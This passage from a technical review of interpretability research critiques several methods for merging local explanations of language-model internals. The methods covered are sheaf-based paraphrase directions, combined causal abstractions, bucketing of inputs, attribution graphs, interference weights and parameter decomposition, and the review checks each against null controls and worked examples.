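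GPT-2 may not belong among the fragile models. In the recall experiment it completed only 15% of facts without interference, so 9.1% under steering could mean that it retained more than half of the facts it could recall. Llama-2-7B fell from about 47% to 4.2%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different samples of facts. Llama-2-13B would be a natural next test because it belongs to the same family as the most fragile model but preserved 32.1% of facts under random steering. Grant and Wang do not give its harmonic mass.

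They also tried to improve steering by using the variable directions, aiming to change a text's style while preserving its facts. The workshop version by Grant and Wang gives the fullest comparison of restriction maps. It includes principal components, a map that maximizes the correlation between paraphrases, and a contrastive map. According to the October paper, the contrastive map emphasizes directions that vary a lot within pairs relative to their total variation. The table shows the percentage of facts preserved.

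| Steering vector | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.4 | 37.0 | 4.2 |
| Full style difference | 31.7 | 26.5 | 13.7 |
| Sheaf, principal components | 29.8 | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| Sheaf, correlation | 41.6 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Sheaf, contrastive | 29.8 | 40.0 | 31.0 |

The 31.0% on Llama-2-7B is clearly better than random steering and the full style difference. It also beats PIXEL, a recent steering method that reached 21.1% in the October experiments. But the map that works best on Mistral is the worst on the other two models, so a user would have to try several maps on each new model. On Mistral, the best sheaf result was not significantly better than random steering. According to the October paper, no correlation or contrastive run exists for Llama-3-8B, which casts doubt on those two entries.

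The measure of style is too lenient to show which method steers best. It counts any output that differs from the unsteered one as a success, so every method scored 100%, including random noise. A vector that hardly affected the style could do well on this test just by leaving the facts unchanged.

### Shuffled paraphrases

The reduction to a covariance matrix no longer holds if each sentence has its own projection and a fitted rotation translates between neighbors. Loops may then have a holonomy, meaning that the rotations around a loop don't cancel out. Javidnia measured such holonomies between contexts in Llama. Grant and Wang built this kind of sheaf for 60 facts with five phrasings each. The phrasings of each fact are connected in a ring, as are the facts that share a relation.

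They measured holonomy on 11 loops in each of four models, with eight coordinates per sentence. On their scale, random rotations score about 4. The models scored between 2.5 and 3.1, so by this comparison their rotations have considerable structure. As a null control, they shuffled the phrasings among facts with the same relation and refitted everything, 20 times per model.

| Model | Real paraphrases | Shuffled paraphrases | p-value |
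|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.92 | 2.78 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.52 | 2.42 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.13 | 2.84 | 0.10 |
| Phi-2 | 3.01 | 2.76 | 0.24 |

None of the differences is significant. The holonomy was about the same whether or not the sentences around a ring were paraphrases, so we can't take it as a sign of how consistently a model represents a fact. Javidnia's only kind of null control, a comparison with random rotations, would not have revealed this.

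Estimation error accounts for some of the holonomy. The rotations have eight dimensions, but each fit used at most six tokens per sentence, which is too few to determine them. When Grant and Wang increased the number of tokens from two to six, Phi-2's score fell from 4.37 to 2.36, and the other models' scores fell too. A larger experiment might still find a small effect, since all four models scored slightly higher with the real paraphrases.

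The workshop version has a similar result for loops in the arrangement of the hidden states. Grant and Wang connected sentences whose GPT-2 hidden states were close together and found a nonzero H¹ in 8 of 25 settings. Random points had a nonzero H¹ in 50 to 71% of trials at comparable thresholds.

### What the sheaf adds

Retrieval, the most successful part of the method, needs only the covariance of paraphrase differences, and the loops have not improved it. When Grant and Wang used the harmonic part of the ring graph to retrieve facts with GPT-2, accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 49.1% for random directions. They also trained projections at several layers to agree across paraphrases, then measured how well the resulting sentence similarities correlated with human ratings. Including the translations between layers and a penalty for inconsistent loops lowered the correlation slightly, from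 0.668 to 0.658 on GPT-2 and from 0.644 to 0.631 on Mistral.

A sheaf would matter more if the representations being compared had no common coordinates, such as the hidden states of a text model and an image model, or of two language models with different widths. No single P could then work at every node. Grant and Wang leave this case to future work. They tested the method on English and French translations, but within one model, Llama-3-8B, where a shared P is enough. Matching on the 20 stable directions found the right French sentence 78% of the time, compared with 59% for the full hidden state. From French to English, the stable directions were slightly worse, at 76% compared with 82%.

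The covariance matrix C can help with merging explanations in a way that the experiments don't explore. For an existing probe w, wᵀCw is the average squared change in its score between paraphrases. If this is small compared with how much the score varies across different facts, the probe's readings are consistent across those paraphrases. But a probe whose score means praise in dialogue and blame in news, as in the triangle with the flipped sign, can still pass this test if both sentences in every pair come from the same context. To catch the reversal, we would need pairs that match a news sentence with its paraphrase in dialogue.

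## Combining causal models that each explain some inputs

A probe can give consistent readings without showing what the model computes from them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) start from explicit hypotheses about the computation and test them by intervening on the model. When a hypothesis holds for only some inputs, they combine it with others, without using sheaves.

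### Testing a hypothesis by swapping

They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, with prompts such as "4+2+8=". The model solves all 1,000 problems, but it could do so in several ways. It might add X and Y first, for example. We can write this hypothesis as a *causal model*, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one:

P = X + Y, output = P + Z.

*Causal abstraction* is a standard for deciding whether a network implements such a model. It requires that for every input b and every intervention i under consideration,

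τ(N(b; i)) = H(b; ω(i)).

N(b; i) is the state of the network on input b after the intervention i, and H gives the corresponding state of the hypothesis. The map τ translates states of the network into values of the hypothesis's variables, and ω translates interventions. So we must get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and apply it to the hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses this idea to define what it means for a system to implement a computation.

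In practice, researchers use *interchange interventions*, the kind of swap that Méloux and colleagues made in the XOR network. Take 4 + 2 + 8 as the base input and 3 + 9 + 7 as the source of the new value. P is 6 in the base and 12 in the source. If we replace the base's P with the source's, the hypothesis predicts an output of 12 + 8 = 20 instead of 14. (The paper's appendix uses the same pair but gives 3 + 9 as 11 and the output as 19.) We then swap the matching part of the network's hidden state and check whether the network also outputs 20. A single pair proves little, because the rival hypothesis that the model adds Y and Z first also predicts 20 here, from the base's X and the source's Y + Z (4 + 16).

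Nobody knows in advance which part of the hidden state holds P, so Pîslar and colleagues search for it. At each layer, GPT-2 represents the prompt by 4,608 numbers, 768 for each of six tokens. A training procedure looks for 256 perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, such that the swap

new state = base state + RRᵀ(source state − base state)

produces the predicted answer as often as possible. Their measure of faithfulness is the resulting interchange intervention accuracy.

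### From separate numbers to a sum

Pîslar and colleagues tested seven hypotheses at each of the 12 layers. In three of them P is one of the numbers, in three it is the sum of two, and in the last it is the full sum. Up to layer 4, they could swap X, Y and Z separately with high accuracy, so the model had not yet added them. By layer 11, only the full sum passed the test. In between, the accuracy of the other hypotheses changed gradually. "P is X + Y" and "P is Z" were the most accurate, but none was fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues attribute the preference for X + Y to the order of the input, since GPT-2 can use X when it processes Y but cannot use Z, which comes later.

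The full-sum hypothesis was perfectly accurate at every layer, even where the model had not added any of the numbers. The swap replaces everything that matters about the three numbers, so the network gives the source input's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis *trivial* because it makes no claim about the steps between input and output.

Hypotheses that a layer stores the sum of two numbers have a milder version of the same problem. If the layer stores X and Y separately, swapping both gives the same result as swapping their sum, turning 4 + 2 + 8 into 3 + 9 + 8 = 20. A successful swap of "X + Y" is therefore evidence of addition only if X and Y can no longer be swapped one at a time. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange accuracy uses only the hypothesis's output and ignores its variables and mechanisms. *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy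 supports a hypothesis on the tested pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction.

### Assigning each input to a hypothesis

An accuracy of 70% could mean that a hypothesis is right about most inputs, or that it is misleading about all of them. Pîslar and colleagues assume that the network can be in different computational states on different inputs. Their *combine* operation divides the inputs into cells and assigns a causal model to each cell. On a given input, only the assigned model's variables are active, and the others have a null value.

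In the paper's example, the size of X determines how the combined model adds X, Y and Z. If X is at most 3, the model adds X and Y first. If X is between 4 and 6, it adds Y and Z first, and if X is larger, it adds all three at once. On 2 + 5 + 7, the variable for X + Y is 7 and the others are null. On 5 + 5 + 7, the variable for Y + Z is 12 and the others are null.

In the experiments, a greedy algorithm finds the cells. For each hypothesis, it uses a graph with the inputs as nodes. The edge between two inputs has weight 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

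1. For each hypothesis, sort the unassigned inputs by how well they are connected, and add them to a set as long as the average edge weight stays above a chosen threshold.
2. Give the largest of these sets to its hypothesis.
3. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no hypothesis can take any more.

Inputs not assigned to any other model go to the trivial model. The *strength* of a combination is the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial models. If every input goes to the trivial model, the combination is perfectly faithful but has zero strength. Assigning every input to "X + Y first" gives full strength but many wrong predictions.

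The threshold applies to an average, so a cell can contain inputs that its hypothesis always gets wrong. Suppose every swap works among 89% of the inputs in a large cell, and every swap involving the other 11% fails. The average edge weight is then about 0.89², or 0.79, just below a threshold of 0.8.

### Strength against faithfulness

For addition, Pîslar and colleagues analyzed layer 7 with thresholds of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, combinations were stronger than their individual members, and the combination of all the hypotheses was the strongest. At 0.8, combinations no longer had an advantage.

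A combination could hardly have done worse than the best single hypothesis, because the algorithm starts with the largest set of inputs that any one hypothesis can explain and only adds to it. The informative result is therefore the size of the gain, and to judge that we need to know how much a combination would gain by chance.

In the second task, GPT-2 evaluates expressions such as NOT (X AND (NOT Y)), where X and Y are true or false, the middle operator is AND or OR, and each NOT is optional, giving 64 inputs. At layer 10 with a threshold of 1, single hypotheses explained at most 50% of the inputs, while some combinations explained 75% or 88%.

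Now suppose the swap has no effect on the network. In half of the 64 inputs, the value of X makes no difference to the answer, as in "X AND false". The hypothesis "P is X" correctly predicts that swapping X between these 32 inputs leaves the answers unchanged, so it passes every test on them. Let X′ be the value of X after its optional NOT. X′ is true in 16 of the other 32 inputs, and swapping one "true" for another also changes nothing. "P is X′" can therefore cover those 16, which brings the total to 48 of 64, or 75%.

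| Hypotheses | Inputs explained, as reported | Most that an ineffective swap could explain |
|---|---|---|
| P is X | 50% or less | 50% |
| P is X or X′ | 75% | 75% |
| P is X's optional NOT, or X′ after the outer NOT | 88% | 75% |

Only the last row exceeds what a swap with no effect would achieve. The real swaps probably did have effects, since the search trains them to produce the predicted changes. But the paper doesn't compare them with swaps that have no effect, and without that comparison, the rise from 50% to 75% is not evidence that combining hypotheses reveals more about the network. The 0.8 threshold is also low for this task, because an ineffective swap would agree with "P is X" on about 75% of all pairs. The addition results are less vulnerable to this problem, since changing a number always changes the sum. With any one hypothesis, an ineffective swap could explain only 10%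 of the addition inputs, for example those with the same X.

### Avoiding conflict instead of resolving it

The cells are patches that do not overlap, so any explanations of them can be joined without contradiction. The combined model does not cover swaps between cells, because the variable we want to copy is null when the source belongs to another cell. The faithfulness threshold covers only pairs in the same cell, so with two equal cells it leaves out about half of all pairs.

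The combine operation has to assign each input to only one hypothesis, so it can also separate explanations that belong together. If the model has added X and Y but not yet Z, then "P is X + Y" and "P is Z" are both true of the same input, with the two values stored in different parts of the hidden state. These are the most accurate nontrivial hypotheses in the middle layers, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

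In their work on long lists, Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who cite Pîslar and colleagues, combine hypotheses in a different way. When a model answers a question about a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie", its position, lexical and reflexive mechanisms all contribute to the same answer. In one experiment, the transplanted state pointed to entry 6 by position and to entry 14 by the reflexive mechanism, while the lexical target varied. The model's scores had a broad bump around entry 6 and sharp peaks at the other two targets, and the signals partly reinforced and partly suppressed each other. Assigning each input to a single mechanism could not describe this, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues let all three act on every input, with an influence that depends on where the entries are in the list. They found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

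The method of Pîslar and colleagues does little to limit how many cells the inputs are divided into. The definition gives each hypothesis one cell, so the limit is the number of hypotheses the researcher proposes, which was seven for addition and 13 for the Boolean task. The strength score does not penalize using more hypotheses. In the extreme case, each input would have its own hypothesis, leaving no pairs to test. The combination would then have perfect strength but explain nothing, much like a lookup table. One remedy would be to penalize each hypothesis and the length of the rule that assigns inputs to it.

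The results also lack such a rule. The division by the size of X was only an illustration, and the algorithm outputs a list of inputs for each hypothesis. This list does not explain why the network would treat 4 + 2 + 8 differently from 4 + 3 + 8. For a task with more inputs than anyone can test, we could not even use the list to choose a hypothesis for a new input.

### Explaining the assignment

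Li, Tan and colleagues address this gap in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). They also build a graph of successful swaps for a hypothesis, but look for a "bucket" of inputs in which swaps succeed in both directions for at least 98% of pairs. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to, using either human-readable properties or dictionary features inside the model.

Li and colleagues tested the position hypothesis on lists of ten clauses in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The algorithm found a bucket made up mostly of questions about the first three clauses and the last one, which matches what Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by hand. A rule based only on the clause's place in the list selected new inputs on which 90% of swaps worked. A classifier based on dictionary features raised this to 98%. The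 position rule therefore explains most of the assignment, but the features contain additional information that Li and colleagues do not put into words.

In a second experiment, GPT-2 learned to compute (A and B) or C. Li and colleagues found a place in the network where swapping the supposed final answer gave the predicted result for about 78% of pairs. The buckets differed in whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the answer is C, so they concluded that this place holds C instead of the final answer. By our calculation, if A, B and C are each true half the time, swapping only C would give the predicted result for 81% of pairs, close to the observed 78%, while a swap with no effect would do so for only 53%. Repeating the procedure on "A and B" led them to A, so they recovered the whole formula from a hypothesis that contained only the output.

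However, the bucket where "A and B" is true provides no evidence of its own. The answer there is always true, so a swap that does nothing passes every test.

The same problem affects their third experiment, on the languages spoken in different cities. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, swapping the part of the hidden state meant to hold the language worked only 14.3% of the time. Li and colleagues found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an accuracy of around 98%. But swapping "English" for "English" should leave the answer unchanged, so the high accuracy does not show that the swapped part holds the language. The position experiment is more convincing because its bucket contains clauses from different places in the list, so most swaps within it should change the answer.

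Restricting the inputs can also make a test too weak to reject a wrong hypothesis. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model whose output depends on one input variable but not on a second. If we only test inputs where the two variables are equal, causal abstraction may not distinguish the real cause from the irrelevant variable. Sorting inputs by where a hypothesis succeeds can produce a set like this, so each bucket should contain inputs varied enough that a wrong hypothesis could fail.

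Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis, and that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. Large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact.

### Causal models linked by sheaves

D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) do join causal abstraction with sheaves in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*. They place a causal model at each node of a network, for example one for each of several AI agents, and compare neighboring models through an abstraction that both share. They argue that every causal model is imperfect and subjective, and that it is a mistake to ask for a single true one. This argument is less persuasive for interpretability, because the neural network is itself a complete causal model of its own behavior, and researchers can test every local explanation against it.

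D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, develop a special case, the *causal abstraction network*. Its nodes hold probability distributions from causal models with different amounts of detail. Each edge connects a detailed model to a coarser one. A matrix V embeds the coarse variables in the detailed model's space, where the two models are compared. In a consistent network, VᵀV = I, so embedding a coarse model and then abstracting it returns the original. D'Acunto and colleagues prove that a consistent, connected network has a global section exactly when its Laplacian sends some nonzero vector to zero. They also give conditions under which a form of diffusion converges to a global section.

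A global section is a strange goal for merging explanations. Suppose a detailed model has two independent variables, a and b, and a coarse model correctly keeps only a. Embedding the coarse model gives (a, 0), so the two agree only if b is always zero. Omitting b therefore counts as a disagreement in the sheaf, even though the coarse model is a perfect abstraction.

In an example from the paper, a model with three variables has two exact abstractions with two variables each. The embedded abstractions occupy two planes in three-dimensional space, and these planes meet in a line. After 100 steps of diffusion, all three distributions had collapsed onto lines. Diffusion made the models agree by removing whatever they could not all express. The paper also defines a measure called *smoothness*, which compares each coarse model with the abstraction of its detailed neighbor. The original models would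 fit perfectly by this measure, so it seems better suited to explanations, which are supposed to leave things out.

The method for learning these networks from data is also limited because it compares distributions and does not use interventions. In the addition task, X + Y, Y + Z and X + Z all have the same distribution, so comparing distributions alone could not show which sum GPT-2 computes. D'Acunto and colleagues avoid such ambiguities by assuming that we already know which detailed variables belong to which coarse one, but for a neural network that is much of what we want to find out. They tested the framework on synthetic data and on a trading system with five agents. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (2026), by the same three researchers, treats the simpler case of Gaussian distributions and also uses synthetic data. The researchers cite the results of Pîslar and colleagues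 as a reason the framework could matter for interpretability, but they have not applied it to a neural network's internal states.

Merging the causal models themselves may be more useful for hypotheses that hold on the same input. Englberger and Dhami (2026), in *One Model to Rule Them All*, study models that share either a part or an abstraction, and give sufficient conditions for a canonical way to merge them. "P is X + Y" and "P is Z" would be a natural pair to try. A merged model would have both variables, and we could test it by taking each variable's value from a different source input. With 4 + 2 + 8 as the base, we might take X + Y from 3 + 9 + 7 and Z from 1 + 1 + 5. If the two explanations are compatible, GPT-2 should answer 12 + 5 = 17.

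## From attribution graphs for single prompts to the whole model

The methods of Pîslar and colleagues and of Li and colleagues require a task and a hypothesis at the start. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, presents a method that needs neither. It traces the steps from a single prompt to the model's next word in an attribution graph, the kind of graph that Zhao and colleagues used to detect wrong reasoning steps. The long-term aim is an account that holds for every prompt.

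### One graph for one prompt

The nodes of the graph are learned features instead of single neurons. Ameisen and colleagues get these features by training a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding a hidden state. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

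Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top choice for the next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct this mismatch by adding the transcoder's errors on that prompt back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the factors that normalize the hidden states. The output then matches the original's exactly.

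With all this frozen, features affect each other linearly. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

a_s × w_st,

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is a weight that stays fixed for this prompt. All the edges into t, including those from words and error terms, add up to its total input. This avoids the flaw in Krasnovsky's score, which compared each input separately with the whole target.

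The error terms, the attention patterns and the set of active features all come from one prompt, so the graph holds only for that prompt. The error terms guarantee the exact match, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing features inside the original model.

One example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In Haiku's graph, one path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of digits, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, for example as roughly 92. Together, the paths determine the answer, 95. When the researchers reversed the activations of the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but ends in 8, like 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because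 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but not always the new value.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much the graphs leave out. In a graph they present as representative for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt, and the rest begins in error terms. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly explained steps, is 0.80. Both figures are for full graphs, and pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses another 20% of the explained behavior.

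Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first. When the researchers applied the same perturbations to the original model and the replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded over later layers.

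Freezing attention also hides some of the most interesting steps. When Haiku is asked which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't explain why the model attended to that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs.

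### Weights that hold for every prompt

Part of each edge does not depend on the prompt. If feature s writes along a direction d_s and feature t reads along a direction e_t, the direct effect of s on t is always the activation of s times the *virtual weight*

V_st = d_s · e_t.

A table of virtual weights for all pairs of features would be a natural start on a global account. But most of its entries could be misleading, because the model has more features than dimensions.

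Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart, and a later layer reads them out along the same directions. The virtual weight from each feature is 1 to its own readout and −0.5 to each of the other two. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the −0.5 weights have no effect on the output. If two features are active with strength 1, the same weights reduce each one's readout from 1 to 0.5. These negative weights arise because three features share two dimensions, not because the model learned that one feature should suppress another.

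Such *interference weights* are connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Olah, Turner and Conerly write that avoiding them was the main reason for studying single prompts, and that they may be the fundamental bottleneck for a global analysis (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025). When they trained two small artificial models on the same task, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In principle, one can identify an interference weight by removing it and checking whether the model's predictions get worse, but 30 million features form hundreds of trillions of pairs, too many to test one by one.

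Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper correction, based on how often features are active together. They multiply each virtual weight by

E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where E is the average over a large collection of text. Suppose t is a feature that makes the model name a game. A source with a virtual weight of 5 that is never active together with t gets a corrected weight of 0. A source with a virtual weight of 1 that has activation 2 whenever t is active gets a corrected weight of 2. In the 18-layer model, this correction removed many unrelated features from the strongest connections of a real feature of this kind.

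The correction also removes some connections that matter. If a source with a weight of −5 always keeps t from activating, the two are never active together, and the corrected weight is again 0. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with inhibition. They also found that many tiny virtual weights become strong after the correction, so the result depends heavily on the activation statistics. A corrected weight is no longer independent of the prompts, because it is an average over a particular collection of text, and another collection could give a different weight.

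For addition, Ameisen and colleagues avoided most of the interference by studying only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense, and they generalized the pattern in the graph for 36 + 59 to other problems. Features for the individual numbers feed "lookup table" features for particular pairs, such as a last digit of 6 with a last digit of 9, which in turn feed features for the sum.

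The middle step is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature were meant to detect sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers contribute. If the feature activates for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also activate for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't sum to 5.

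This is the closest the paper comes to a global account, but it covers only one kind of prompt. Addition is also unusual because the researchers could plot what every feature does on every problem. Even so, they had mislabeled some features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For instance, they mistook the feature for 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined what remains after removing the interference from an entire model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to estimate the effect of each virtual weight on the output. For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model should predict "E" after the fragment "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This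 weight rarely matters because other paths outweigh it, and when it does matter, it makes the prediction worse.

Writing out all the virtual weights expanded the model to about 331 million numbers. Turner and colleagues found that deleting the 70% with the least effect on the output raised prediction loss by only 0.01 (the model's loss was about 3.3). But that still left about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. When they kept only 1%, roughly the size of the original, the predictions became much worse. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped at least slightly on average.

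Some useful weights were also misleading on their own. The strongest positive inputs to a feature for line breaks came from positions in the text, which would suggest that the feature responds to position, but a second path through attention canceled these inputs almost exactly. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits, and that the best hope is a different set of features in which fewer weights matter.

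### Pooling graphs over many prompts

Another way to get beyond single prompts is to combine the finished graphs. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this for several phrasings of one fact. It scores how strongly each feature moves when the fact is edited, adds up the scores over all word positions, and pools them over the phrasings with a power mean,

(average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1/2, a feature that scores 1 on both of two phrasings gets a pooled score of 1, and one that scores 2 and 0 gets 0.5. With p = 2, the pooled scores are 1 and about 1.41. The choice of p therefore determines whether the pooled list favors features that recur across phrasings or features that score high on only one.

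Before pooling, *Circuit-Diff* discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings. This makes the pooled result consistent by removing the features on which the local explanations conflict. But if a feature really plays opposite roles in two phrasings, a global account should describe when it plays each role.

Plain addition can hide the same conflict. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, sums a feature's effects over all positions in the image. A feature that adds 3 to the target in one place and subtracts 3 in another then seems to have no effect. The paper warns of this and builds the full graph before summing, so it at least finds such features.

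Other work makes it easier to read many graphs without merging them. A graph often contains several features with similar roles, which researchers group by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) clusters features to reduce this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give feature descriptions to a language model and let it form the groups. In 97 of 100 prompts with two-step questions about capitals, the language model found a group for the intermediate step. They then annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review. This produces a large collection of local explanations, but merging them would also require matching the groups across graphs by something more reliable than their labels.

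### Dividing up the weights

A transcoder computes with parts that the original model does not have. *Parameter decomposition* instead splits the network's own weights into components, and every prompt uses some subset of the same components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes three requirements: the components add up to the original weights, the network needs as few of them as possible on any given input, and each is as simple as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters.

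Parameter decomposition splits a matrix into components that each read one direction and write along one direction, and there are many ways to do this. For example, the matrix that leaves a pair of numbers (x, y) unchanged is the sum of a component that outputs (x, 0) and one that outputs (0, y). It is also the sum of a component that outputs half of (x + y, x + y) and one that outputs half of (x − y, y − x). If every input has the form (x, 0) or (0, y), the first split needs only one component per input, while the second always needs both, so sparsity favors the first. But sparsity can't help choose between splits if all of their components are used on every input. For this reason, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expects the method to have trouble separating circuits in one layer that are all active at every position of every prompt.

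A second network learns to estimate how important each component is at each word position. During training, the method fully or partly removes many different combinations of the unimportant components and penalizes any change in the output. Some combinations are random, and an adversary chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

Removing all the unimportant components together would be too weak a test. If one component adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though each one affects it. Worse, one could pass the test by inventing a separate component for every training example, which would amount to a lookup table.

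The stricter test is also meant to let local explanations merge. Suppose the components in a set S₁ explain the output on one prompt, and those in S₂ explain it on another. On the first prompt, any component only in S₂ is unimportant, so switching it on or off should make no difference. The union of S₁ and S₂ should therefore reproduce the output on both prompts. If the decomposition passed the test for every combination, local explanations would be guaranteed to merge in this way.

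It does not pass for every combination. When the adversary had 20 steps to search for a damaging combination, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions). With 160 steps the difference was 25, so the altered model gave almost no probability to the words the original rated likely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, since an adversary can exploit random noise in circuits that are not in use, but they do not know how much robustness merging needs. The worst case may be the wrong standard, because merging only requires the unions of sets that real prompts use. One could test this by joining the sets for more and more randomly chosen prompts and checking when the outputs begin to change.

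The decomposition had room for 38,912 components but used only about 10,000 in total, and an average of 205 at each word position. When the model ran with only the components estimated to have some importance, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. In a separate comparison, the method used nearly the same number of components when given between half and four times as much room, while transcoders kept filling larger dictionaries with more specialized features.

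Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs from these components. The model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with probability 0.586, and "his" after "The prince lost" with probability 0.512. The table shows the probability of the right word in three graphs.

| Graph | Components | All others removed | Others removed by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, without adversarial pruning | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
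| Princess, with adversarial pruning | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Prince, with adversarial pruning | 160 | 1.000 | 0.383 |

The six-component graph is simple, but it predicts "her" more confidently than the model does. This is a warning sign, because the graph has left out the parts of the model that favor other words. The graph still works when "lady" replaces "princess", but a similar six-component graph for the prince predicts "his" even when the sentence is about a princess. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the literature on circuits probably has this problem, because researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything else at once.

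The larger graphs overlap more. Of the 150 components in the graph for the princess, 95 also appear at the same position in the graph for the prince, including those that respond to the verb "lost". Merging the two graphs gives a set of 215 components. As we add more prompts, the merged set will approach all 10,000 components, which sum to the network itself. A merged set can therefore be correct without explaining much. An explanation also has to describe how the components interact, but the attribution graphs only show how strongly one component influenced another on a given prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone.

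They also tested whether understanding a component lets them change the model's behavior predictably across all inputs. They edited a component that is active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but standard fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They had chosen this task because the model seemed to have a few components just for emoticons.

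### Where the disagreement goes

Graphs from one transcoder draw their features from the same dictionary, so researchers don't have to translate between them, as Javidnia had to between contexts with separate coordinates. However, the graphs may have few features in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", looked for a feature that was active on all of them, and found none. Features became more specialized as the transcoder grew, so a larger dictionary captures more of the model but leaves fewer shared features for comparing explanations across prompts. Researchers can restore the overlap by grouping features, but then the agreement between explanations depends on how they draw the groups.

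Using a different type of transcoder can also change the explanation of a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", to which the answer is Denmark. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. Some of these activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder compresses the chain into features at the first layer, so its graph doesn't show this reinforcement. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the reinforcement also happens in the original model.

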